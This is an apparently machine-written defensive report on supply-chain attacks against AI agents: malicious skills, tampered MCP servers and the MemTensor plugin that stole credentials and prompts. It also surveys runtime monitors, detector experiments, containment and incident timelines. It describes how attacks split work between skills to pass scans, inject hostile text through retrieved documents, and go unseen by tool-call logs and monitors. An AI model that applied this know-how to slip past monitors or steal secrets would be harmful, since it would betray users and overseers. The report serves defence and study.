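Some skills are harmful only in combination with others the agent has installed. One skill might have a good reason to read private files, and another might have a good reason to send messages. Yang and colleagues cite attacks that divide the work between skills in this way, so that each skill passes a scan. To detect these attacks, a defender has to examine all of the agent's skills together or watch what the agent does with them.

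## The MemTensor malware and monitoring at run time

MemTensor develops MemOS, open-source software that gives AI agents a long-term memory. An npm plugin connects it to OpenClaw, fetching relevant memories before the agent reads a prompt and saving new ones afterwards. MemOS is also available on PyPI as MemoryOS. On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of both packages. The malware ran when people used the software rather than when they installed it, so a monitor watching the running agent had a good chance of recording it.

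### Malware that started with the agent

The four malicious releases appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC, according to 林 (2026) in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*. Three were versions of the npm plugin, with clean versions in between, and the fourth was MemoryOS 2.0.34. At 09:16, nearly seven hours after the first release, Zanki (2026) published a warning for the security company Socket, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*.

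The malware, called sckit, was a separate program hidden in the packages. The npm plugin launched it when OpenClaw started and again whenever the agent recalled a memory. StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), found that the plugin passed sckit the agent's environment variables and, at each recall, the text of the user's prompt. In MemoryOS, sckit started as soon as a program imported the package. Sckit looked for cloud keys, SSH keys, access tokens for GitHub, npm and PyPI, and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers' server.

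Sckit could also receive commands from that server and publish infected packages with the tokens it stole, but there is no evidence that it spread this way. Aikido found no public repositories infected by sckit, and by 28 September nobody had confirmed any infected packages beyond MemTensor's two, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*.

Turning off installation scripts, as npm 12 does by default, gave no protection because sckit didn't use one. A seven-day waiting period would have kept out all four releases, which the registries had removed by 28 September. A one-day wait might have been too short, because npm was still offering the malicious versions when The Hacker News reported the attack on 23 September, and it is unclear when npm deleted them.

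Reports differ on how the attackers got in. SafeDep's reconstruction, the most detailed, found that they had changed MemTensor's build jobs on GitHub to expose the jobs' publishing tokens. For npm they used short-lived branches, created and deleted several times, and for PyPI they used unsigned changes outside the main branch. This required write access to the repositories, and Antipov says nobody has confirmed how they got it. 林 reports that they used a maintainer's GitHub account. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how they got into the account, and the name on an unsigned change is weak evidence because anyone can forge it.

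Trusted publishing would have left MemTensor with no stored tokens to steal. However, attackers who can change a project's build jobs may still be able to publish through those jobs, as in the attack on Red Hat's packages.

### What a monitor can record

Every program has to ask the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. A monitor can record these requests, which are called system calls. On Linux, many monitors use eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a chosen event occurs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that administrators can attach such a monitor without restarting the machine, and that a compromised agent has difficulty tampering with it because the monitor runs outside the agent's process.

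On a machine with the MemTensor plugin, a monitor of this kind would have recorded OpenClaw launching an unfamiliar program, sckit, from a hidden folder. Sckit then searched the user's files for npm settings, SSH keys and other credentials, which a memory plugin has no reason to do. The monitor would probably have missed the theft of OpenClaw's environment variables, though, because the plugin passed them directly to sckit, which didn't need to open a file to read them.

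Network monitoring records which addresses a machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends. It would have shown a connection to a domain unrelated to MemTensor, but the timing would have looked normal because the genuine plugin also contacts an outside service when the agent recalls a memory. Encryption usually hides the content of such traffic. *AgentSight* (2025) addresses this by using eBPF to intercept an agent's encrypted communications as well as its system calls, so that an investigator can compare the actions requested in the model's output with what the machine did.

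A company can also log the agent's own tool calls. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes monitoring that records every call to an MCP server with its context, counts requests, searches the arguments for known attack patterns and checks for unauthorised sequences of calls. In the MemTensor attack, this log would have shown nothing more suspicious than an ordinary memory recall, because the plugin's code, not the agent, launched sckit.

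The postmark-mcp server, whose hidden copies left through the genuine Postmark service, would have been harder to catch.

| What the defender monitors | MemTensor plugin | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and files | An unfamiliar program starts and opens credential files | Nothing unusual |
| Network connections | A connection to an unrelated domain | A normal connection to Postmark |
| The agent's tool calls | A normal memory recall | A normal request to send an email |
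| Content sent to the outside service | Credentials and prompts | A recipient the user did not choose |

A defender could notice the theft only by comparing the message Postmark received with the one the user had asked for, either in Postmark's logs or in a proxy between the server and Postmark. Most actions are harder to check than an email's list of recipients. For example, if a skill recommends a financial product because the skill's publisher earns a commission, a monitor can compare the recommendation with the user's question and still find nothing wrong.

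### Attacks that came to light at run time

People discovered several of the attacks described earlier through behaviour at run time, but usually without a dedicated monitor. An engineer noticed the malicious LiteLLM release because it overwhelmed a laptop, and reported it 79 minutes after the first upload. Slow logins exposed the xz Utils backdoor after 34 days. Zenity found the Paperclip skills by running them with a live agent in a sandbox, 21 days after they turned malicious. The first two discoveries depended on side effects that a more careful attacker would have avoided, and the third depended on researchers choosing to test those skills.

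Scanners that examine new releases have a better record for speed. StepSecurity says its feed flagged a wave of malicious npm releases on 4 August 2026 within minutes of each publication. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it isn't evidence for runtime detection because the feed monitors the registry rather than users' machines. Microsoft's discovery of the AsyncAPI attack may be an exception. Microsoft credits its threat intelligence team, which had records of build machines downloading the malware, but that doesn't establish that a runtime alert came first.

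The case for runtime monitors therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Experiments with runtime monitors

The largest of these experiments compares what system calls and an agent's own logs reveal. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, using Claude Haiku 4.5, in a closed container. In some sessions it used tampered copies of 31 real MCP servers. In others, the hostile instructions came from a file, a web page, the agent's memory or the user. Each session produced about 3,500 system events, a transcript and a list of the tools offered to the agent.

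Ten detectors then scored each session. The researchers measured how well the scores separated malicious sessions from harmless ones using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the ten detectors, which were trained on other examples of the same attacks.

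| Attack | Agent's logs only | System calls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Hostile text in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The first row is closest to the MemTensor attack, since the component steals the data without the agent's involvement and almost nothing appears in the transcript. Attacks that only change what the agent reads or writes are easier to see in the transcript but leave few traces in the operating system. A defender who can collect both kinds of record should do so.

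The test more relevant to a new attack used attacks from a family the detectors had never seen. In that test, XGBoost, a standard statistical method, scored 0.75 with system calls and 0.85 with both kinds of evidence. A small language model that King and colleagues had trained on system calls alone scored highest, at 0.92.

Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, scored 0.57 with its default rules, barely better than guessing. Those rules were written for servers, and many flag events such as unexpected shells and file writes, but coding agents open shells and write files all day. A company that installs Falco on its developers' machines without adapting the rules should expect very little useful warning.

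These scores are not detection rates, because the share of attacks a detector catches depends on the alert threshold its operator chooses. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can still raise many false alarms or miss many attacks. The detectors also judged each session after it had ended, so the experiment gives no evidence that they could have stopped a theft.

It also left out agents built into editors and desktop apps, and agents that were already running when monitoring began. Many people use agents in these ways. When the researchers switched to a different agent and model, one detector's score fell to 0.66 because it relied on a count of temporary files that Claude Code always creates and the new agent often didn't. Companies therefore need to retest a detector whenever they change agents, and probably after major updates too.

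Malware that has not yet acted is harder to detect. The main results count a session as malicious only if the attack took effect. When King and colleagues also counted sessions where the agent had loaded a malicious component but not used it, the scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18. This drop is expected because a component that does nothing leaves nothing to record.

For the same reason, a short trial before approval can't replace continued monitoring. One group of test servers in *MCPShield* (2026) behaves properly at first and switches to malicious tools between the fifth and fifteenth call. A trial can also miss malicious instructions in a skill if the agent happens to ignore them on that run, though they may still succeed later. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills and ran them in a sandbox, they confirmed 94.5% of the attacks in code but only 75.8% of those in text.

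Other experiments report false alarms or compare monitoring with code analysis, on a smaller scale:

- *SkillGate* checks a skill file when the agent loads it, so it can catch text that changed after installation. In its developers' test on 1,650 files, it caught 76.9% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. ClawVet, a conventional scanner, caught 89.3% but wrongly flagged half of the harmless files.
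- *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately dangerous MCP servers. Running them and watching their behaviour exposed all nine, while reading their code exposed two. The gap says little about the two methods in general, because the code reader could not yet handle JavaScript, the language of the seven servers it missed.

SkillGate's false positive rate is low enough to check one company's skills, but malicious skills are so rare in large registries that most of its alerts there would be false. It also would not have inspected the MemTensor malware, which was a compiled program in a plugin rather than text in a skill file.

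### When the alert comes too late

The main objection to runtime detection is that a credential stealer can finish before anyone reads the alert. In StepSecurity's test, the durabletask malware stole credentials less than four seconds after the package was imported. Attackers also reach their victims quickly. npm accepted the first malicious TanStack packages at 19:20:39 UTC on 11 May, and according to Grafana Labs the malware was running on its build machines by 19:21.

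The objection is correct about the first theft, but much of the harm in these attacks came later. The MemTensor plugin passed sckit another prompt each time an agent recalled a memory, and postmark-mcp kept copying emails. An alert after the first prompt or email would have protected the rest. Sckit also waited for further commands from its server, so stopping it early would have prevented whatever the attackers planned next.

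The delay between the theft of a credential and its use varies greatly. In the attack on Nx, the malware used a contributor's GitHub token within 74 seconds. The attacker who stole LiteLLM's publishing token probably held it for more than a day before using it, and Grafana's stolen credential led to the first malicious change after 60 hours. Revoking the credentials within an hour of the theft would have been too late at Nx but could have prevented the other two attacks.

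An alert also helps people who have not been attacked yet, as when the LiteLLM engineer's report led PyPI to quarantine the package.

Still, only an automatic block can prevent a theft that takes four seconds, and automatic checks are fast enough to do it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) timed several systems that check each call to an MCP tool. Copying a file took about 2.3 milliseconds without a check, and most systems added less than a third of a millisecond. The slowest added seven to eight milliseconds, partly because it worked differently. A language model typically takes seconds to choose its next action, so nobody would notice the delay.

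Automatic blocking is difficult because it has to be right without a person's judgement. A wrong alert wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a wrong block can stop a release or break an agent's task halfway through. Most of the detectors in the experiments are not accurate enough for this, but a narrow rule can be. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed design for running agents on company servers, gives the example of a sandbox that should contain no access token. If a program in the sandbox tries to open the location where a token is normally stored, the monitor Tetragon can terminate it immediately. A legitimate program would rarely need to look there.

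### Containment and its costs

Containment puts limits in place before the malware runs, so it doesn't depend on detecting the malware in time. If the memory plugin had run in its own sandbox, with access only to its memory service, sckit would have found no credentials in files and could not have reached the attackers' server. However, OpenClaw ran the plugin inside the agent's own process. A sandbox around the whole agent has to allow access to everything the agent legitimately needs, which may include the user's mail and code.

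MCP servers are easier to isolate because they are separate programs. *AgentBound* (2025) gives each server a list of permissions and runs it in a container that enforces them. *AgentBound* reports that this prevented malicious servers from sending data out. Almost all of the added delay came from starting the container. The delay was proportionally largest for simple servers, such as one for Google Maps, but a server usually starts once and runs for the whole session.

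Rules enforced by the operating system can cover the agent itself. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden actions and tells the agent why, so that it can try a permitted approach. In 361 test tasks, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that agents showed without it, and the tasks took 1.9% to 8.4% longer. The block would also apply to malware, but the explanation would not help there, because malware doesn't follow the agent's reasoning. The system is designed for rules about actions, which made up 45% of the rules its developers collected, and it can't judge the content of what an agent writes.

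A list of permitted addresses would have blocked sckit's connection to its server, even if nobody had yet reported that server as malicious. Such a list is less effective when attackers use a service the victim also needs, as the Nx Console malware and postmark-mcp did. Sckit's self-spreading functions also used GitHub, npm and PyPI, which most developers' machines need to reach.

The list of allowed addresses takes work to maintain. Every new tool may need new addresses, and if approval is slow, people will ask for broad exceptions or turn the block off. Logging traffic first makes this easier. GitHub's preview firewall for build jobs records outgoing traffic, so a project could use it to learn which addresses its jobs normally contact before blocking the rest. Build jobs are a good place to start because they do much the same thing every time, whereas a developer's laptop is much less predictable.

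Short-lived credentials limit the damage after a theft, but until it expires, a short-lived token is as powerful as a long-lived one, so it should also give access only to what the job needs. Moving to such tokens takes effort, and some services do not support them. For example, npm's trusted publishing did not work with the build service CircleCI until April 2026, according to GitHub.

Another option is to give the agent a handle instead of the secret. A handle is a reference that a separate program exchanges for the real value when a permitted tool needs it. But in the tests in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, handles gave no protection when the caller already knew the secret, because it could send the secret as ordinary text. Handles therefore have to be in place before the agent first sees a secret, and any secrets it has already read need replacing.

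Containment also makes detection more useful. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends treating a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign of an attack. If a memory plugin tries to contact an unknown domain and the sandbox refuses the connection, the defender gets the alert before losing anything. Without containment, the alert would come after the theft. The refused connection still needs attention, because the attacker may try a permitted route next.

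### Grafana's missed credential

After an alert, somebody has to stop the component and revoke any credentials it could have stolen. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends preparing a single action that revokes an agent's identity, shuts it down, cuts off its network access and ends its open sessions. Staff should rehearse this action. If all the agent's access depends on that identity, revoking it is enough even when the program keeps running. But on a developer's laptop, where a stealer may have copied dozens of unrelated passwords and keys, there is rarely a single identity to revoke.

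The order of these steps can matter. Security Boulevard's *the tanstack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026) reports that the TanStack malware left behind a script that checked the victim's GitHub token every 60 seconds and deleted the victim's home directory if the token had been revoked. The safer response was to shut down the infected machine, revoke the token from another machine, and recover any files without restarting the infected system. Shutting the machine down first is worth a few minutes' delay in revoking the token, but a delay of days would give the attacker time to use it.

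Grafana Labs responded to the TanStack attack by replacing the credentials it believed the malware had exposed. It missed one, which an attacker used to copy all the company's repositories.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | The malware runs on Grafana's build machines and leaks credentials |
| 14 May, 07:21 | An attacker makes the first malicious change through the automated account grafana-delivery-bot |
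| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the break-in |
| 16 May, 19:33 | Grafana has suspended or replaced all credentials it knows to be affected |
| 17 May, 23:23 | Grafana has dealt with the last credential the attacker might have reached |

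Most of Grafana's code is public, which limited the loss, but the private repositories contained internal tools, parts of its cloud service, and the names and email addresses of business contacts. Grafana refused to pay the ransom. The security company Mandiant later searched Grafana's logs and found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the software delivered to users.

The clean-up took much longer than the attack. Grafana froze all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May, one repository at a time. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 applications connected to GitHub and reviewed 2,300 pull requests in a single critical repository. Replacing every credential the build machines could reach on 11 May would have been far less disruptive.

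Grafana says that, based on the data it had in May, it appeared to have replaced everything. Incomplete data is a common problem, because logs may not record every secret that malware reads. A record of opened files would help investigators, but it would not list secrets taken from memory or environment variables. It is safer to replace every credential the infected machine could reach, even without evidence of theft. This requires an up-to-date list of those credentials, which a company should prepare before an attack.

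Grafana has since introduced a service that issues short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. If the missed credential had been one of these, it would almost certainly have expired during the 60 hours before the attacker's first malicious change.

Grafana has also added more alerts. An alert on that first change would have come six hours before the copying began. But after learning of the ransom demand, Grafana took nine hours to confirm the break-in and another two to suspend the credentials. The response may have been slower because it was a Saturday and because a ransom claim may take longer to check than a suspicious change. At the same pace, a response that started at 07:21 on 14 May would have finished at about 18:24, roughly five hours after the attacker started copying. To prevent any repositories from being copied, Grafana would have had to suspend the bot's account first and investigate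 afterwards.

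## What prevention and detection did in each case

The tables below compare 13 of the incidents, first on prevention and then on detection. Where several controls would probably have stopped an attack, the first table gives the one that takes the least effort.

| Incident | What failed | Checks it passed | Cheapest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| durabletask, May 2026 | Attacker stole a publishing token | PyPI's token check | One-day wait |
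| agent-framework, November 2026 | Unknown | PyPI's check of the uploader | One-day wait |
| Axios, March 2026 | Attacker hijacked a maintainer's account | npm's account check | One-day wait |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | Aqua left old credentials working, and Trivy then exposed LiteLLM's token | Trivy's signature, PyPI's token check | Revoking all old credentials at once |
| MemTensor, September 2026 | Attackers made build jobs expose their tokens | Token checks at npm and PyPI | Seven-day wait |
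| TanStack, May 2026 | Unsafe build job and shared cache | Trusted publishing, provenance | One-day wait |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | Unsafe build job, then a hijacked bot account | Provenance | Merging a fix someone had already proposed |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | Attacker stole a contributor's token | Publisher badge, malware scan | Second approver |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A leaked token had too much access | Amazon's tests | Second approver |
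| ClawHub, January 2026 | Almost anyone could publish | Minimum account age | Refusing skills that require an outside download |
| Paperclip copies, July 2026 | Publisher turned clean skills malicious | Any check made before the change | Using Paperclip's own repository |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Publisher turned a clean package malicious | Any review of the early versions | Using Postmark's own code |
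| xz Utils, 2024 | Attacker became a trusted maintainer | The project's own review | Nothing cheap |

| Incident | Time available | Who noticed first, and how | What victims lost first |
|---|---|---|---|
| durabletask | Up to 105 minutes | Security companies, from the code | Cloud and developer credentials |
| agent-framework | 45 to 55 minutes | Endor Labs' malware detection | Azure and build credentials |
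| Axios | About 3 hours | Socket's scanner, from the malicious dependency | At OpenAI, possibly a signing certificate |
| Trivy and LiteLLM | Up to 12 hours, then 2.5 hours | For LiteLLM, a user whose laptop froze | Secrets from build jobs |
| MemTensor | About 7 hours or more | Security companies, from the code | Credentials and prompts |
| TanStack | Several hours | StepSecurity, from the code | Cloud keys and access tokens |
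| AsyncAPI | Uploads spread over 90 minutes | Microsoft's threat intelligence team | Control of infected machines |
| Nx Console | 18 to 36 minutes | The publisher, from an unexpected email | Access to GitHub's internal repositories |
| Amazon Q | More than a day | The publisher, while investigating its build service | Nothing known |
| ClawHub | Days | Researchers, from the skills' instructions | Passwords and cryptocurrency wallets |
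| Paperclip copies | 21 days | Zenity, from a sandbox run | Credentials |
| postmark-mcp | About 8 days | Koi's scanner, from a change in behaviour | Copies of emails |
| xz Utils | 34 days | An outside developer, from slow logins | Nothing known |

### Failures that stronger prevention could have closed

In the first nine incidents, attackers used the identity of an honest publisher. Better security at the publisher could have stopped at least eight of them, usually with a fix that was already well known. Whether it could have stopped the ninth, agent-framework, is unclear because Microsoft has not explained how the attacker got in.

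In the last four cases, the attackers published from their own accounts or from accounts a project had willingly given them, so stronger identity checks would not have helped. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for the security training company SANS, points out that a legitimate publisher account does not guarantee a legitimate release. In the Nx Console attack, the account was legitimate but the release was not. In the postmark-mcp case, both were legitimate, and the package still stole email.

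Users had less control than publishers. They could set a waiting period, which would have kept out most of the malicious package releases, but they could not make TanStack separate its caches or Nx require a second approver.

### Who noticed first

Someone other than the publisher noticed the attack first in 11 of the 13 incidents. Security companies or researchers were first in nine of these, and users whose machines had become slow were first in the other two. Wiz's *durabletask* reports that PyPI quarantined the releases in the durabletask attack after Wiz had analysed them.

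This count probably overstates how much better outsiders are at detection. Security companies publicise what they find, whereas a publisher that blocks an attack may never mention it. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. Still, publishers clearly shouldn't rely on noticing an attack themselves.

In the LiteLLM, agent-framework, Nx Console and postmark-mcp attacks, much of the exposure came after someone had noticed the problem. Faster detection would have helped less than faster removal of the malicious code once it was found.

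### How much two layers catch together

Suppose prevention misses 5% of attacks and detection misses 20%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get past both. That is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that attacks which beat prevention are no harder to detect than other attacks. The general rule is:

share missed by both = share that beats prevention × share of those that detection also misses

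If detection misses 60% of the attacks that beat prevention, both layers miss 5% × 60% = 3%, three times as many.

A detector's overall score doesn't show which of these situations applies. Out of 1,000 attacks, 50 would get past prevention, and detection would miss 30 of those. If it also missed 170 of the 950 attacks that prevention stops, it would miss 200, still 20% of the total. With the same overall scores, the share of attacks missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 5%. A company that wants to add a detector should therefore test it on attacks that got past its existing checks.

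A small overlap between the layers' failures makes a large difference. In the example where both layers miss 3%, the correlation between their failures is only about 0.23, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together.

In the CyberDual experiment, AI reviewers looking for planted bugs tended to fail on the same attacks. GPT-6-Sol failed on 9.2% of all attacks but on 31% of those that Claude Sonnet 5 failed on. Both models failed on about 4.4% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% expected if their failures had been independent. All three reviewers failed on 28 of the 1,088 attacks, when only one or two such failures would be expected under independence. Some attacks were harder for every reviewer, even for models from different companies.

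### Why failures coincide

Two tools that look for the same signatures, such as known malicious file names or addresses, will miss the same new attack. Read warns that anyone who searched for agent-framework 1.26.1 by its file names would miss 1.26.2, which the attacker uploaded 33 minutes later with different names. A scanner and a runtime monitor that both relied on the 1.26.1 file names would both have missed 1.26.2.

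Buying prevention and detection from one vendor can have the same result, because both may rely on a single database. One break-in at the vendor could also disable both. If the same language model checks a skill before installation and the agent's actions afterward, an innocent-sounding explanation may cause both checks to miss an attack.

Checks can also depend on the same secret. TanStack's releases passed trusted publishing, provenance and any rule about the expected build job. All three relied on the identity of one release job, so an attacker who controlled code in that job could pass them all.

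Defense layers are less likely to fail against the same attack when they use different evidence. A waiting period depends on a release's age, a scanner on its contents, and a network monitor on where it sends data. Stealing a publishing token does not by itself get an attacker past any of them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. It also recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. Otherwise, malware that controls an agent might erase the evidence of its activity.

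Code review and process monitoring provide different kinds of evidence, but neither could show whether postmark-mcp's users wanted the extra copies, so adding another tool of either kind would have achieved little.

### The cost of detecting an attack late

So far, the arithmetic has treated a detected attack as harmless. In fact, the victim loses whatever leaves before containment. If every attack would do the same damage when left alone, the total loss is:

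loss = attacks missed by both layers + detected attacks × share of the damage done before containment

The table applies this to the 50 attacks out of 1,000 that beat prevention. The loss is in units of one complete, undetected attack.

| | Independent failures | Detection misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed by both layers | 10 | 30 |
| Attacks detected | 40 | 20 |
| Loss if a tenth of the damage comes before containment | 14 | 32 |
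| Loss if half the damage comes before containment | 30 | 40 |
| Loss without any detection | 50 | 50 |

Detection reduces the loss by only a fifth in the worst combination here, but by almost three-quarters if the failures are independent and the response is fast. A company may therefore gain more from faster containment than from a slightly better detector. With independent failures, cutting the damage before containment from a half to a tenth saves 16 units, while a perfect detector with the slow response would save only five.

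Damage before containment depends on the malware. It can be low for a component that copies emails one at a time, and high if the attacker immediately uses the data a stealer collects.

Prevention avoids cleanup, a benefit these totals don't reflect. Even a quickly detected infection may require replacing every credential on a machine.

### Three positions on what to do first

#### Repair prevention

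SLSA makes the best case for improving prevention. In the TanStack attack, isolated builds would have blocked the poisoned cache, and safer job settings would have kept outsiders' code from using the repository's permissions. SLSA argues that "the controls to close most of those gaps exist today". A publisher that closes them also protects everyone who uses its packages, including people who have never heard of it.

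SLSA has a stake in the answer because it promotes its own framework, but it doesn't claim that prevention is enough. It says that "monitoring fills what neither SLSA nor policy can anticipate", and the monitoring it recommends for failed builds is mostly the publisher's job. The main weakness of this position is that users depend on publishers. A user may wait years for a repair, and no repair helps when the publisher is the attacker.

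#### Assume some components are malicious and monitor them

Palo Alto Networks argues that eliminating risk is unrealistic for autonomous systems, and that prevention, detection and response should work as one continuous loop. It wants limits on what agents may do as well as monitoring. Its argument for monitoring fits the four incidents in which attackers used their own accounts, because defenders could not have relied on the publisher's security.

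Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends real-time monitoring and then presents Prisma AIRS, the company's own product for securing agents. This commercial interest is no reason to reject the argument, but a buyer should ask for results on attacks that got past other defences. The incidents support runtime monitoring less than the argument suggests, because most of the discoveries came from examining releases.

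#### Reduce what components may do

The six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. In their hypothetical example, a purchasing agent has access to email, contracts and payments. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its access and approves payments. Because the attacker acts under the agent's identity, the logs look legitimate and nobody receives an alert.

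This example shows why limits on a tool's access can work when identity checks and monitoring both fail. If the minor tool had never had a route to the payment system, nobody would have needed to recognise the attack to protect that system. The limits would also apply to previously unseen attacks.

The agencies have no product to sell, and they don't bear the consequences when caution makes an agent less useful. An agent that can't read email can't be used to steal it, but many people want an agent to handle their email. Reducing access therefore works best when a component doesn't need that access, as with a scanner that can read publishing tokens. It could not have protected the emails that postmark-mcp had to send.

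The disagreement arises partly because SLSA is written for people who build and publish software, whereas the agencies mainly advise organisations that deploy agents. A company that does both can fix its own build jobs and limit components from publishers it can't control.

### What official and community guidance asks for

The closest thing to a common checklist is a list of ten risks from OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list in December 2025. The fourth risk, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", but the list puts the Amazon Q attack under the second, tool misuse. A company that prepared only for ASI04 could therefore overlook a relevant case.

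ASI04 has nine controls, according to Velida, in *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, who quotes them while applying them to a health-data agent. They include:

- signed records of where components came from, and an inventory of them
- fixed versions, lists of approved packages, and automatic rejection of unverified ones
- sandboxes with strict limits on network access and system calls
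- repeated checks of signatures and hashes at run time, with monitoring for unusual behaviour
- gradual release of changes, with automatic reversal if behaviour changes

Another of the nine is a kill switch, which SecureW2's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes as a way to revoke or isolate a compromised component immediately. It would have been useful in several of the incidents, which continued well after they were discovered.

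Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained* says that OWASP uses postmark-mcp as its worked example. The case shows why the controls need to work together. The attacker owned the npm package, so they could have signed the malicious version or produced accurate provenance for it. A list of approved packages would have helped only if it specified versions or excluded unfamiliar publishers. Testing each update for changes in behaviour would have been more likely to catch the attack, if the tests checked who received the emails.

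The six cyber agencies give similar guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. They ask organisations to keep a registry of trusted third-party components and allow only approved versions of tools. They also recommend overlapping layers of security, and automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Automatic restrictions make sense because, as the agencies acknowledge, compromised components can be very difficult to detect and agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

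In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a shorter list that again combines limited permissions, continuous monitoring and validation of third-party tools.

NIST, the US standards institute, appears in this guidance mainly through its general frameworks. The agencies recommend its Secure Software Development Framework for building software and its Zero Trust Architecture, which requires a system to verify every request, even from inside the organisation's network. A NIST researcher also sat on the board that reviewed OWASP's list, but this doesn't make the list a NIST standard.

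None of this guidance ranks prevention and detection against each other. OWASP numbers the risks but not the defences. The agencies prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", which puts safety above speed but doesn't rank the safeguards. They also leave open practical questions such as how old a release should be before installation and how quickly staff should respond to an alert. An organisation with a small budget therefore has to decide for itself which safeguards to buy first.

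### What each layer costs

The same control can be nearly free for one kind of user and expensive for another.

| | Prevention | Containment | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single developer | Free settings, plus time to check updates | Some work to set up a container | Free scanning is available, but nobody is on call |
| Company | A download proxy and staff to approve important components | Permissions for each tool, with frequent requests for exceptions | Log storage, adapted rules and staff to respond |
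| Registry | Scanning every release, human review and appeals | Little control over users' machines | Sandbox tests and a team that handles reports |

#### A single developer

One developer used ordinary tools to protect Velida, a health-data agent. It uses exact package versions and runs in a container without administrator rights. Dependabot checks its packages, build actions and container images every week. The code defines the agent's 12 tools in advance, so the agent can't load a new one while it runs.

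The agent records its tool calls and outgoing web requests, which Velida describes as only partial runtime monitoring. The record of tool calls would not show a package stealing data without using a tool, as the MemTensor plugin did. The logs are also of little use unless the developer reads them.

A developer may not need to pay for a scanner, because Aikido includes malware scanning in its free plan and rescans projects every night. A nightly scan would usually come too late to stop credential-stealing malware that runs at installation, but it could prompt the developer to replace the stolen credentials the next morning. For one person, setting up fixed versions, a waiting period and a container is a better use of the first few hours than setting up a monitoring system that needs constant attention.

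#### A company

A company can do the work of prevention once for many people. One proxy can enforce a waiting period for every developer, and one review of an MCP server can serve all the teams that use it.

Staff are likely to be the main cost of detection. Suppose 500 developers each run ten agent sessions a day, and a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of them. Checking those 50 false alarms at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours a day, roughly one person's full-time work. Covering nights and weekends too would take about five people, because a week has 168 hours.

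A smaller company could limit monitoring to its build servers and the few agents that handle money, email or customer data. It could automatically suspend any agent that breaks a narrow rule, then investigate during working hours. This would occasionally interrupt legitimate work, but the company wouldn't have to pay for a night shift or wait until after the weekend to respond.

#### A registry

A registry spends more in total, but each improvement protects all its users. This matters because publishers do much of the work of prevention while other people get most of the benefit. A maintainer who spends a day securing a release job may never see the attack it prevents. Registries can correct some of this imbalance by making the safer setting the default, so that publishers have to opt out of it.

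The easiest improvement may be to act faster on credible reports. If PyPI had suspended LiteLLM when the first report arrived, the exposure would have lasted about 80 minutes instead of 152. A registry could let a small group of proven researchers trigger a temporary suspension and have staff review each one within an hour. A mistaken suspension would break some builds, and attackers might try to abuse the system to take down popular packages. The registry should automatically restore the previous clean version and remove researchers who repeatedly make false claims.
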